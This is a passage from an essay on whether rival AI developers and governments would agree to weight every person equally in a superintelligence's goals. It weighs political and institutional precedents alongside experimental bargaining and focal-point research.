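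The other half of the deal, two senators for every state, has become more unequal over time. The Rhode Island Department of Labor and Training's *State Population Estimates* (2026), a table of Census Bureau figures, lists Wyoming's population as 588,753 in July 2025. California had about 39.4 million people, so a Wyoming resident has about 67 times the Senate representation of a Californian.

European governments compromised when dividing the seats in the European Parliament. Under *degressive proportionality*, a larger country gets more seats, but each of its members represents more people. For the 2024–2029 term, the European Council (2023), made up mainly of the member states' leaders, gave Germany 96 seats and Malta 6. Thomas (2026), in *Where is the EU's population growing the most?*, reports 83.5 million people in Germany, or about 870,000 per seat. Malta's National Statistics Office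 (2026), in *World Population Day*, reports 588,254 people in Malta, or about 98,000 per seat. A resident of Malta therefore has nearly nine times the representation of a resident of Germany.

Many allocations fit the definition of degressive proportionality. Germany has about 142 times Malta's population and 16 times its seats. Penrose's square-root rule, which is also degressively proportional, would give Germany about 12 times Malta's seats. The European Council asked the Parliament to propose an "objective, fair, durable and transparent" method by the end of 2026, which suggests that the principle alone hadn't produced one. A compromise between equal states and equal people has to specify how much weight to give each, and there is no obvious choice.

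The European Union does count people equally in one voting rule. Most laws need the support of 55% of its national governments, and those governments must also represent 65% of its population. A German and a Maltese person count the same toward the 65%. But this is only a test for a coalition of governments, which cast the votes.

Each member state has one vote in the UN General Assembly, so Tuvalu's vote counts as much as India's. Powerful countries can tolerate this partly because most of the Assembly's resolutions are only recommendations. Five countries have a veto in the Security Council, which can impose binding sanctions and authorise force. If the same pattern held for a superintelligence, governments would be much more willing to support equality in an advisory forum than in the system's instructions.

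Countries don't have equal votes, even formally, in the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble. Their votes depend mainly on *quotas*, the amounts they contribute. According to GlobalCapital's *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division*, the United States has 16.5% of the votes, enough to block any decision that needs an 85% majority. India has about 2.6%. Per person, the United States has about 27 times as many votes as India. Changing the quota formula also takes 85% of the votes, which the Boston University Global Development Policy Center (2025) says gives the United States and Europe an effective veto over reform.

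Even those percentages can misstate a country's influence. Suppose three countries have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a decision needs 51. The first country can win with either of the others, and the other two can't win without it, so the country with 1 vote has as much power as the country with 49. The Banzhaf index measures a member's power by counting the winning coalitions that would lose if that member left. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025), a paper on the IMF, cites evidence that the United States has much more power there than its share of the votes suggests. It also describes a proposed change that lowered 38 countries' voting weights but raised their voting power. Parties who wanted to give everyone equal influence would have to check the decision rule as well as the weights.

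Critics of these institutions rarely ask for one person, one vote. The United States held 16.05% of the votes in the World Bank's main lending arm as of April 2026, according to the Bank's page *United States*. Vestergaard and Wade (2025), in *How Western states keep the lead in the World Bank*, argue that China, India and Indonesia are badly underrepresented there, but they judge this by each country's weight in the world economy, the standard that members have repeatedly promised to follow. GlobalCapital mentions population growth, alongside economic growth, among developing countries' reasons for wanting more IMF votes, but the parties have not agreed to use population as the measure.

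| Body | What it equalises or measures | Result per person |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Senate | States | One Wyoming resident has the weight of 67 Californians |
| European Parliament | A compromise between states and people | One resident of Malta has the weight of 9 residents of Germany |
| UN General Assembly | States | One Tuvaluan has the weight of about 147,000 Indians |
| IMF | Mainly economic size | One American has the weight of about 27 Indians |

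No major world body gives everyone on Earth equal weight. ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, is one of the few that have let individuals around the world vote directly. In 2000 it held an online election for five of its directors, one from each region of the world. About 130 people voted in Africa and nearly 18,000 in Asia and the Pacific, so an African voter had well over a hundred times the weight of an Asian one. ICANN abandoned direct elections two years later.

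### What human rights guarantee

Human rights look like a better precedent because they are meant to cover everyone. The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights on 10 December 1948 by 48 votes to none. Six communist governments, Saudi Arabia and South Africa abstained. But states cast the votes, and hundreds of millions of people in Africa and Asia were still under colonial rule, with no government of their own in the Assembly.

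Article 1 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights states that all human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights. Article 2 gives everyone the Declaration's rights without distinction based on race, sex, religion, property, national origin or other status, or on the status of the country they come from. These articles help settle who "everyone" is, because "all human beings" includes infants and uncontacted tribes. Negotiators who wanted to defend Arbital's boundary would struggle to find a more widely known text.

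Equal rights do less to settle how much weight each person should get, because they mostly guarantee everyone a minimum, such as freedom from torture and an adequate standard of living. If Rosa has a mansion and everyone else has a decent flat, she hasn't violated anybody's right to housing. Similarly, a superintelligence could keep everyone on Earth safe, fed and free from torture while giving developer A's staff 60% of the influence over the rest of the future. People might have excellent objections to that arrangement, but most of them would be hard to base on these rights.

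Article 21 comes closer to an equal share in a decision. Its third paragraph makes the will of the people the basis of a government's authority and requires genuine elections with "universal and equal suffrage". But its first paragraph covers only each person's right to take part in the government of their own country. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a binding treaty from 1966, has the same limit, since its Article 25 gives every citizen the right to vote in elections with universal and equal suffrage. In 1996 the committee that monitors the treaty interpreted this as requiring one person, one vote within the framework of each state's electoral system.

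So the treaty doesn't entitle a Maltese citizen to vote in Germany, or every resident of Malta to vote in Malta. Malta's National Statistics Office reports that 31.1% of the country's residents are not Maltese citizens. The European Union counts them in the population it uses to allocate seats, but Article 25 lets Malta exclude them from national elections.

A defender could answer that a superintelligence powerful enough to shape everyone's life would be a kind of world government. If a government's authority rests on the will of the people, the people in this case would be all of humanity. I think Article 21 works much better as an argument for this than as a precedent, since its drafters had national governments in mind and nobody has ever applied it to the whole world at once. The leading AI powers also differ in how far they have accepted the narrower duty. The United States ratified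 the covenant in 1992, while China signed it in 1998 and has not ratified it.

### Equal shares of the atmosphere

States have at least considered dividing one global resource per head. The atmosphere, oceans and forests can absorb only a limited amount of greenhouse gas each year without further warming. In *Global Warming in an Unequal World* (1991), the Indian environmentalists Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain objected to a report by an American think tank, the World Resources Institute, which divided this capacity among countries in proportion to their emissions. They argued that the capacity belonged to all of humanity, so each country's share should be proportional to its population. Under their proposal, a country that used less than its share could sell the rest.

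The Global Commons Institute, a small group in London, developed the idea into a plan called *contraction and convergence*. It works in three steps:

1. Governments agree on a limit for total emissions in each future year, and the limit falls over time.
2. Each country starts with a share of the total equal to its present share of emissions.
3. Its share then moves gradually towards its share of the world's population, and reaches it by an agreed date.

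In a simple version, each country's share is (1 − c) × its original share of emissions + c × its share of population, where c is the degree of convergence and rises from 0 to 1. A rich country that starts with 24% of emissions and 4% of the people would have a 14% share halfway through and a 4% share at the end. If total emissions have fallen from 100 units to 50 by then, its allowance will have dropped from 24 units to 2. For a poor country that starts with 4% of emissions and 16% of the people, the allowance would rise from 4 units to 8.

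Britain's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution recommended the plan in 2000, and in 2007 the German chancellor Angela Merkel argued for converging emissions per head. Supporters ran into many of the problems that face equal weighting. They had to choose a year after which population growth would no longer increase a country's allowance, because otherwise governments could gain from having more people. They disagreed about whether to equalise only future emissions or also count what countries had emitted since the industrial revolution. Agarwal and Narain themselves didn't want to treat methane from a subsistence farmer's rice field like carbon dioxide from a luxury car.

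In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialised countries instead accepted targets relative to their own past emissions, in most cases those of 1990. The European Union was to cut its emissions by 8%, the United States by 7% and Japan by 6%, while Australia was allowed an 8% increase. Developing countries had no binding targets. Starting from past emissions preserves most of the existing inequality. If two countries emit 20 and 10 tonnes per person and both cut by 7%, they end up with 18.6 and 9.3, and the first still emits twice as much per person. The United States never ratified the protocol. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments gave up on a common formula and let each country set its own target.

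This episode counts against equal weighting. States were dividing a global resource, and equal shares per person were simple, well known and backed by a respectable moral argument, but the states chose a method based on what each country already had. The most likely explanation is that the countries with the most to lose from equal shares could refuse them, and A and B could refuse equal weighting too.

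Defenders can point out that the Paris solution wouldn't work for a value target. Countries can all name their own emission targets and accept that the total is too high. If every party named its own weight in a single superintelligence, the weights would add up to far more than 100%, and somebody would have to reduce them. GlobalCapital makes the same point about IMF votes, where one country's gain has to come from the others. The negotiators would therefore need a common formula much more than the climate negotiators did. That makes a focal point more valuable, though it doesn't make equal weighting more appealing to the powerful parties.

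### When AI developers ask the public

AI developers have also created a few small precedents. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write principles for a chatbot. Participants proposed rules on an online platform called Polis and voted on each other's proposals. They all had the same right to vote, but the organisers scored proposals by agreement across groups rather than by total votes. Polis sorted participants into opinion groups based on how they had voted, and the organisers multiplied together the groups' rates of agreement with each proposal.

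Multiplying the groups' support rates can rank a less popular proposal above a more popular one. Suppose one group has 700 people and another has 300. If 90% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one support a proposal, it has 75% support overall and a score of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. A second proposal with 65% support in both groups scores higher, at about 0.42, despite having less support overall. The method treats the groups alike, so each member of the smaller one has more influence. This is a sensible way to find rules that people on both sides can accept, but it is another case in which people trying to be fair departed from weighting each person 1/n.

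At Meta's forum on generative AI, also in 2023, about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to contentious questions and explain their choices. It compared the results with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, then changed some passages and rejected or postponed other suggestions.

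A random sample of 1,000 people from all 8.3 billion would treat everybody equally, because each person would have the same chance of having a say. None of these projects drew such a sample. An Indian living outside the chosen countries had no chance of taking part in Anthropic's or Meta's project. The developers also decided what to ask and what to do with the answers. If their staff remember these projects during a negotiation over value targets, they will remember a precedent for developers consulting the public and then deciding for themselves.

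### Precedents that don't fit

A precedent can serve as a focal point without closely matching the new case, so these objections aren't decisive. Schelling thought that precedent influences bargaining far more than its logical importance or legal force could explain. A strike settlement or a debt agreement often sets a pattern for later ones, even when the circumstances differ. After long arguments over complicated formulas, the parties can end up copying the shares from an earlier, "logically irrelevant" negotiation. He suspected that bargainers often lose the will to argue once they see a dramatic precedent.

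American districting gives some support to this view. The Supreme Court required states to equalise their districts, but the justices couldn't agree on why, and they left open whether states could count voters instead of total population. Yet by 2016 all fifty states had chosen, without being told to, to use total population from the census, and only seven adjusted the figures in any meaningful way. The census was already available, everyone knew how to use it, and few people disputed the choice.

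On this view, people negotiating over a superintelligence could adopt one person, one vote even though nobody designed it for that purpose. Schelling also lists population among the quantities that negotiators have used to divide costs and benefits, so shares based on population wouldn't seem strange to a diplomat.

But if negotiators can borrow a rule from national elections despite the poor match, they can just as easily borrow one state, one vote from the General Assembly, vetoes from the Security Council, or quotas from the IMF. Schelling noticed that committee members bring certain precedents into prominence because they took part in the earlier negotiations. The officials negotiating over superintelligence are more likely to have worked on trade deals and arms treaties than to have drawn electoral districts. Ordinary people might think of voting first, which is another reason to expect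 equal weighting to work better as a slogan for outsiders than as a rule for governments to converge on.

Negotiators might also combine several precedents, as the delegates did in 1787. They could divide half of the influence equally among all living people and the other half among the powerful parties. If A and B split the second half 60-40, A would get 30%, B would get 20%, and a farmer would get half of an equal share. A and B would both refuse this compromise in the earlier example, where a race had a 20% chance of ending in disaster. But if the chance of disaster were 60%, and they divided the remaining 40% in the same proportions as before, a race would be worth only 25% to A and 15% to B, so both would do better under the compromise. "Half each" is also about as easy to remember as "everyone equally".

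## Whether people settle on equal shares when they know they are unequal

Equal shares might seem obvious to two strangers with nothing to tell them apart, but much less obvious to developers A and B, who know each other's spending, chips and government backers. Economists have studied this by introducing differences between people and seeing whether they still divide a sum of money equally.

### A hundred dollars and a tax bill

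Schelling asked people to divide $100 with a partner without communicating. Each wrote down a claim. If the two claims came to $100 or less, both got what they had claimed, and otherwise neither got anything. Of 40 people, 36 claimed $50. Two people picked at random from the 40 would both have claimed $50 about four times in five.

Schelling then disguised the same problem as a tax bill. Two people with yearly incomes of $100 and $150 had to pay $25 between them. Each wrote down what they would pay, and if the offers fell short of $25, each had to pay the full $25. This is the same as charging each of them $25 and refunding $25 if they can agree on how to divide it. The incomes didn't affect what either person could gain, but 7 of the 10 people with the lower income offered $10 and 5 of the 6 with the higher income offered $15, which splits the bill in proportion to income. Schelling thought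 they ignored graduated taxes, which charge richer people a higher rate, because there are many ways to graduate a tax and none is obvious.

When he added details such as family size and spending habits to the problem, most people on both incomes went back to splitting the tax evenly. He gave no figures for this version. He argued that the extra facts obscured the income difference, so people responded only to the cruder cue of equality.

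So one clear difference can lead people away from equal shares, but they can return to them when several differences compete. If A can keep the talks to a single measure, such as computing capacity, a division in proportion to it might look as natural as the 10–15 tax. If the others bring up spending, population and safety records, equal shares may be the only answer everyone can still settle on. Schelling noticed that negotiators can deliberately add definitions and data to obscure an otherwise obvious outcome.

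But the two people paying the tax returned to equal shares only with each other. For A and B, that would mean a 50–50 split, with nothing for anyone else.

A third problem involved $16 that one person had lost and another had found. The owner offered a $2 reward and the finder demanded half. Each had to write down a final claim, and they would lose all the money if the claims came to more than $16. Before they wrote anything, a respected mediator with no power over them suggested $11 for the owner and $5 for the finder, and told each that the other had heard the same suggestion. All eight owners and all seven finders followed it. Schelling thought an even split seemed less obvious here because an owner and a finder have no compelling moral or legal equality.

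The parties' own proposals can work in the same way. In another game, two people had to pick the same letter out of five, and each knew only their own prizes. One of them proposed R, the letter that was best for them, before the organiser cut off communication. R was then picked by 5 of the 8 people who had proposed it and 8 of their 9 partners. Supporters of any rule, including equal weighting, therefore have a good reason to propose it early and publicly.

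In a later card game, a difference between the players had a weaker effect. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020), a survey of this research, describes the game, in which Judith Mehta and colleagues dealt cards to pairs of players who had to pool their four aces to get £10. When each player held two aces, 95% of them demanded £5. When one held three and the other held one, about half of the players in each position still demanded £5. Among those with one ace, 33% asked for £2.50, but 12% of those with three asked for £7.50. Twice as many of the players with three aces asked for £6, which looks like a compromise between two kinds of fairness, equal shares and shares in proportion to the aces each player held.

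### What ten cents can do

Isoni and colleagues distinguish focal points based on labels from those based on payoffs. People choose heads over tails because of a label, since both pay the same. They choose $50 each at least partly because of what each person gets. Equal weighting is closer to a payoff-based focal point, because it would stand out mainly for giving everyone the same share. A slogan such as "everyone counts equally" may also help people remember it.

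Salience is easier to study with labels than with payoffs, because hardly anyone prefers the letter X for its own sake. People who choose equal payoffs may be looking for something obvious, or they may simply like equality, so it is hard to tell how much of an even split's appeal comes from its salience. The difference matters in a negotiation, because a party that doesn't care about equality could still choose equal shares as a focal point, but would have no other reason to choose them.

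Schelling's heads-or-tails game had suggested that labels still help players coordinate when their interests conflict. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) tested this more carefully in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*. Two students each chose X or Y, and each won $5 if they matched. Most chose X, and two random players would have matched 64% of the time. In other versions, one player got slightly more for matching on X and the other slightly more for matching on Y. The instructions, reproduced in the paper's web appendix, told players outright that matching was in both their interests.

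According to Isoni and colleagues' survey, a difference of only ten cents brought the expected rate of matching down to 38%, worse than tossing coins. With differences of $1 and $5, it was 46% and 47%. On these figures, about three quarters of the players in the ten-cent version must have chosen the option that paid the other person more. When the difference was $1 or $5, most chose the option that paid themselves more. So players apparently tended to give way over a small difference and hold out over a large one, and pairs failed to match when both players gave way or both held out.

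In one experiment, higher stakes helped people match their choices when both would win the same amount, but not when one would win more. Parravano and Poulsen (2015), in *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*, asked 288 students to put a slip marked A or B in an envelope. With equal prizes, raising the amount from £5 to £15 raised the expected rate of matching from 72% to 96%. When one player would win a fifth more than the other, the rate was about 50% whether the prizes were around 50p, £5 or £15. We can't safely extrapolate from £15 to a superintelligence, but these results don't support the hope that very high stakes will make rivals converge on a label.

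### Inequality or conflict

Conflicting interests and unequal results usually go together, so it isn't clear from these games which one causes the trouble. *The pizza night game* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) separates them with a story about a couple who have to meet for dinner but can't communicate. In one version, she prefers pizza and he prefers steak. In the other, they choose between two pizzerias and neither minds which, but she will enjoy the meal more than he will at either one, so the results are unequal even though their interests don't conflict.

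The experiment used a computer screen showing a grid, two money discs and a base for each player. Players got paid if they claimed different discs, and the obvious choice was usually the disc nearer their own base. The table shows how often two of the 200 students would have claimed different discs.

| Payoffs | One disc near each player | No obvious choice |
|---|---|---|
| The same for both players | 80% | 46% |
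| One player gets more whichever way they agree | 73% | 44% |
| Each player does better under a different agreement | 51% | 38% |

Inequality alone did little to prevent agreement, even when one player would get £17 and the other £4. Conflict over which outcome to choose did much more. Two people might agree quite easily on one of two methods for auditing an AI, even if the same person would gain more than the other under both. But they can't avoid conflict over how to weight people, because for almost any rule, there is another that one of them would prefer.

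A conflict of interests can cause trouble even when the players don't know about it. According to the survey, a 2019 experiment found that players who knew only what the discs were worth to themselves claimed the nearer disc less often than players who knew that their interests conflicted. This is some evidence against Arbital's hope that people will agree more easily before they know whose values a method will favour. The evidence is weak because the players were using a label, while Arbital has in mind a principle that people could defend to each other.

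Differences between the players can affect which outcome they reach much more than labels on the options do. In a 1993 experiment by Russell Cooper and colleagues, also in the survey, two players could agree on either of two outcomes, each giving one player 600 points and the other 200. They reached the outcome that favoured the first player in 19% of cases. The experimenters then let the first player end the game at the start with 100 points each. This option should have been useless, since both players would do better under either agreement, but the first player now got the 600 points in 63% of cases. When the first player could instead send a non-binding message, they got the 600 points in 96% of cases.

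This should worry defenders of equal weighting. A developer with a lead might seem the natural party to get a larger share, even if the lead gave it no leverage. If that developer also announced its preferred outcome first, the others might find that outcome hard to ignore.

Those players had no equal option. In 2014, Matthew Jackson and Yiqing Xing had players choose among three colours. Two colours each favoured a different player, and the third paid both the same amount, which was between the two unequal payments. When nothing else made a colour stand out, more people chose the equal one than either of the others. Indian participants were more likely than Americans to follow a prompt towards an unequal outcome, while Americans responded more to a prompt towards the equal one. Isoni and colleagues report that when one outcome paid 7 and 6 and the other paid 6 each, 40% of people chose the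 equal outcome, although it paid one player less and the other no more. When the equal outcome paid both players less than the unequal one, hardly anyone chose it.

### Leaving money on the table

People negotiating over a value target could talk to each other, which should help them agree. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2014), in *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling*, gave 312 British students, in pairs, 90 seconds to divide sets of discs. Each student could see their partner's claims and change their own. If both were still claiming the same disc at the end, neither got anything.

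Talking helped a great deal, but about a fifth of the pairs still got nothing when the shares had to be very unequal. With two £5 discs and no cue about who should take which, 155 of 156 pairs took one each. With a £5 disc and a £6 disc, 150 pairs did so, even though one person had to accept £1 less. With a £3 disc and an £8 disc, 122 pairs took one each and 32 got nothing.

In some games with three discs, the players could get equal amounts only by leaving one disc unclaimed. Each row below covers 84 pairs.

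| Discs | Took equal amounts and left a disc | Took everything and split it as evenly as possible | Got nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5, £1, £5 | 8 | 73 | 2 |
| £4, £3, £4 | 6 | 66 | 12 |
| £5, £5, £5 | 5 | 64 | 15 |

In the last game, most pairs preferred a 10–5 split to taking £5 each. The experimenters also tried to make the equal division stand out by putting one of the equal discs near each player and the third in the middle. The total number of pairs that chose equal amounts rose only from 19 to 22 out of 252.

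These results bear quite directly on A and B. Equal per-person weighting treats them alike but leaves each with almost no influence. To developers that care only about their own people, this is like taking equal amounts and leaving nearly all the money unclaimed. Students rarely did that when the unclaimed disc was worth £1, let alone £5. Unlike the students, A and B could also split everything 50–50 and leave nothing unclaimed, because influence doesn't come in indivisible discs.

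The comparison is unfair to equal weighting in one important way, because an unclaimed disc benefited no player, whereas the influence that A and B gave up would go to everyone else. If a developer cares about those people, that influence isn't wasted.

Rivals might also tolerate inequality less than these students did. Isoni and colleagues suggest that the students accepted unequal shares because the rules gave both of them the same opportunities. They contrast this with an experiment by Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe in which the players' opportunities differed. In that experiment, 22 of 48 pairs settled on 45 points each, while 19 chose an outcome that was better for both players, with 46 points for one and 75 for the other. A and B will not have equal opportunities either, so they may insist on an equal split more than the students did, though again only between the two of them.

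Labels still had some influence once the students could talk. When a £6 disc lay near one player and a £5 disc near the other, the player near the £6 disc got it in 100 of the 151 pairs that shared them. With £8 and £3 discs, the player near the £8 disc got it in 64 of 116 pairs, which could easily be chance. Players seem to have used the discs' positions to decide who got slightly more, but not when the difference was large enough to matter much to them.

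Many players waited for the other player to give in. In one version of the game with three £5 discs, 57 of the 84 pairs had not agreed after a minute, and about seven in eight of the players in those pairs were claiming £10. Most pairs reached a deal in time because one player gave way before the deadline, but in a race to build a superintelligence, neither side would know exactly when the deadline was.

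### Earned shares

Developers will say that they deserve more because they built the system. Karagözoğlu and Riedl (2010) tested claims of this kind in *Information, uncertainty, and subjective entitlements in bargaining*. They asked pairs of people to answer a general knowledge quiz and then bargain over a salary budget. For some pairs the budget depended only on their joint score, while for others there was a 75% chance that it was random. They also told some pairs which of them had done better, without giving the scores.

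That information shifted both opening proposals and final agreements from an equal split towards the better performer. Players also conceded less and later, and bargained for longer. When the budget depended only on their scores, opening proposals favoured the better performer more than when luck could have set it, and concessions were again smaller and later. So developers should be more likely to settle on equal shares if nobody can tell who contributed most, or if success looks largely like luck, and less likely to do so if they work on a joint project that keeps careful accounts of who contributed what.

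In *On the influence of hard leverage in a soft leverage bargaining game*, Bolton and Karagözoğlu (2016) added a precedent and unequal power. They told 86 pairs of students that the better-performing department head had received 75% of the salary budget in the past. The budget was now smaller, and the players had to divide it themselves after a quiz. Some pairs bargained freely for ten minutes. In others, the better performer could end the talks at any time with a final offer, which the other player had to accept or reject. In the rest, the better performer made a single offer without any talks. In every case, both players got nothing if they failed to agree.

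| Power of the better performer | Average share in agreed deals | Pairs that failed to agree |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond free bargaining | 55% | 1 of 29 |
| Could end the talks with a final offer | 60% | 0 of 29 |
| Made a single offer without talks | 64% | 2 of 28 |

Nearly all the deals fell between 50–50 and 75–25. In free bargaining, they clustered at an even split and at about 60–40. When the better performer made a single offer, the cluster at the even split disappeared.

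Before they bargained, the players estimated what a neutral arbitrator would think fair. Better performers put their own fair share at about two thirds, and even the weaker performers put it at 56% to 59% on average. Letting the better performer make a final offer hardly changed these judgements and didn't change the better performers' opening demands. It mainly affected the weaker performers' first counter-offers, which gave the better performer an average of 45% in free bargaining and 54% when the better performer could make a final offer. Only 3 of the 29 players who had this option used it.

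A could benefit from its ability to race in much the same way without ever threatening to race. B might offer more because both knew that A could walk out.

The precedent may have mattered as much as the quiz. Bolton and Karagözoğlu compare their results with an earlier experiment in which the player who made the offer had earned the money but there was no 75–25 precedent. An even split was the most common settlement there, and players rejected 31% to 44% of demands for more than half. Players in the new experiment rejected only 7% of single offers. The two experiments differed in other ways, so this is weak evidence, but one plausible explanation is that the precedent gave the better performer a definite number to ask for. A developer that argues "we built it" has no such number, unless, for example, A and B have already signed a contract to share costs 60–40.

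Other studies that Bolton and Karagözoğlu cite, by Nejat Anbarcı and Nick Feltovich, are somewhat more favorable to defenders. In these studies, settlements depended on what each side would get without a deal, but substantially less than standard theory predicts. A might therefore settle for less than 60%, though that is still very far from accepting an equal per-person share.

### Famous rivals

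Even without a conflict of interest, people can fail to choose the one option that differs in kind from the rest. Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, paid students $5 if they and a partner chose the same item from a list of three. When the list paired the city of Tianjin with two little-known American presidents, James Buchanan and Franklin Pierce, 64% chose Tianjin. When the presidents were the famous Abraham Lincoln and George Washington, 22% chose Tianjin.

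The students could see which item was different. When the experimenters asked other students to match a partner by finding the odd one out, 80% chose Tianjin from the list with Lincoln and Washington. In the ordinary game, though, most students chose one of the two famous names, and they matched about a third of the time, no more than if they had chosen at random. Replacing Tianjin with the better-known Shanghai didn't help, because the students then split almost evenly among the three names.

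This makes the argument from uniqueness weaker than Schelling's lone house and lone crossroads suggested. Equal weighting may be the only rule under consideration that favours nobody, and the parties may all recognise this if asked. But "America leads" and "China leads" would be far more familiar to most delegations and could still distract them. A chair who asked the parties for the rule that favoured none of them might get a different answer from one who just asked for proposals.

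### From students to governments

Nearly everyone in these experiments was a student dividing a small sum with one other person. A meeting of developers and governments would differ in ways that would probably make agreement on equal weighting more likely in some respects and less likely in others.

Delegations might be better than individuals at finding a focal point. In an experiment by Isoni and colleagues, each side was either one person or a group of two. The groups chose the obvious option more often, especially when the difference in payoffs was small. Real delegations also have months to think and can hire people to find out what the other side considers obvious.

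More parties would make it harder to match on a label, because one dissenter could prevent a match. But they might also make equal shares more attractive, since ten parties would have many more differences to argue about than two. Schelling's cluttered tax problem is some reason to expect this, though he didn't report the numbers and the problem involved only two taxpayers. The ten parties could also divide everything equally among themselves and leave nothing for anyone else.

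The most serious gap in this evidence is that all these players were dividing money only between themselves. When they chose equal shares, each usually kept about half of the total. Under equal weighting, the negotiating parties would have to give almost everything to people outside the negotiation. In a closer test, two people could agree either to take $50 each or to divide $100 equally among themselves and 98 strangers, leaving both with $1. Both options are equal divisions, but Schelling's 36 people who claimed $50 could choose only the first of them.
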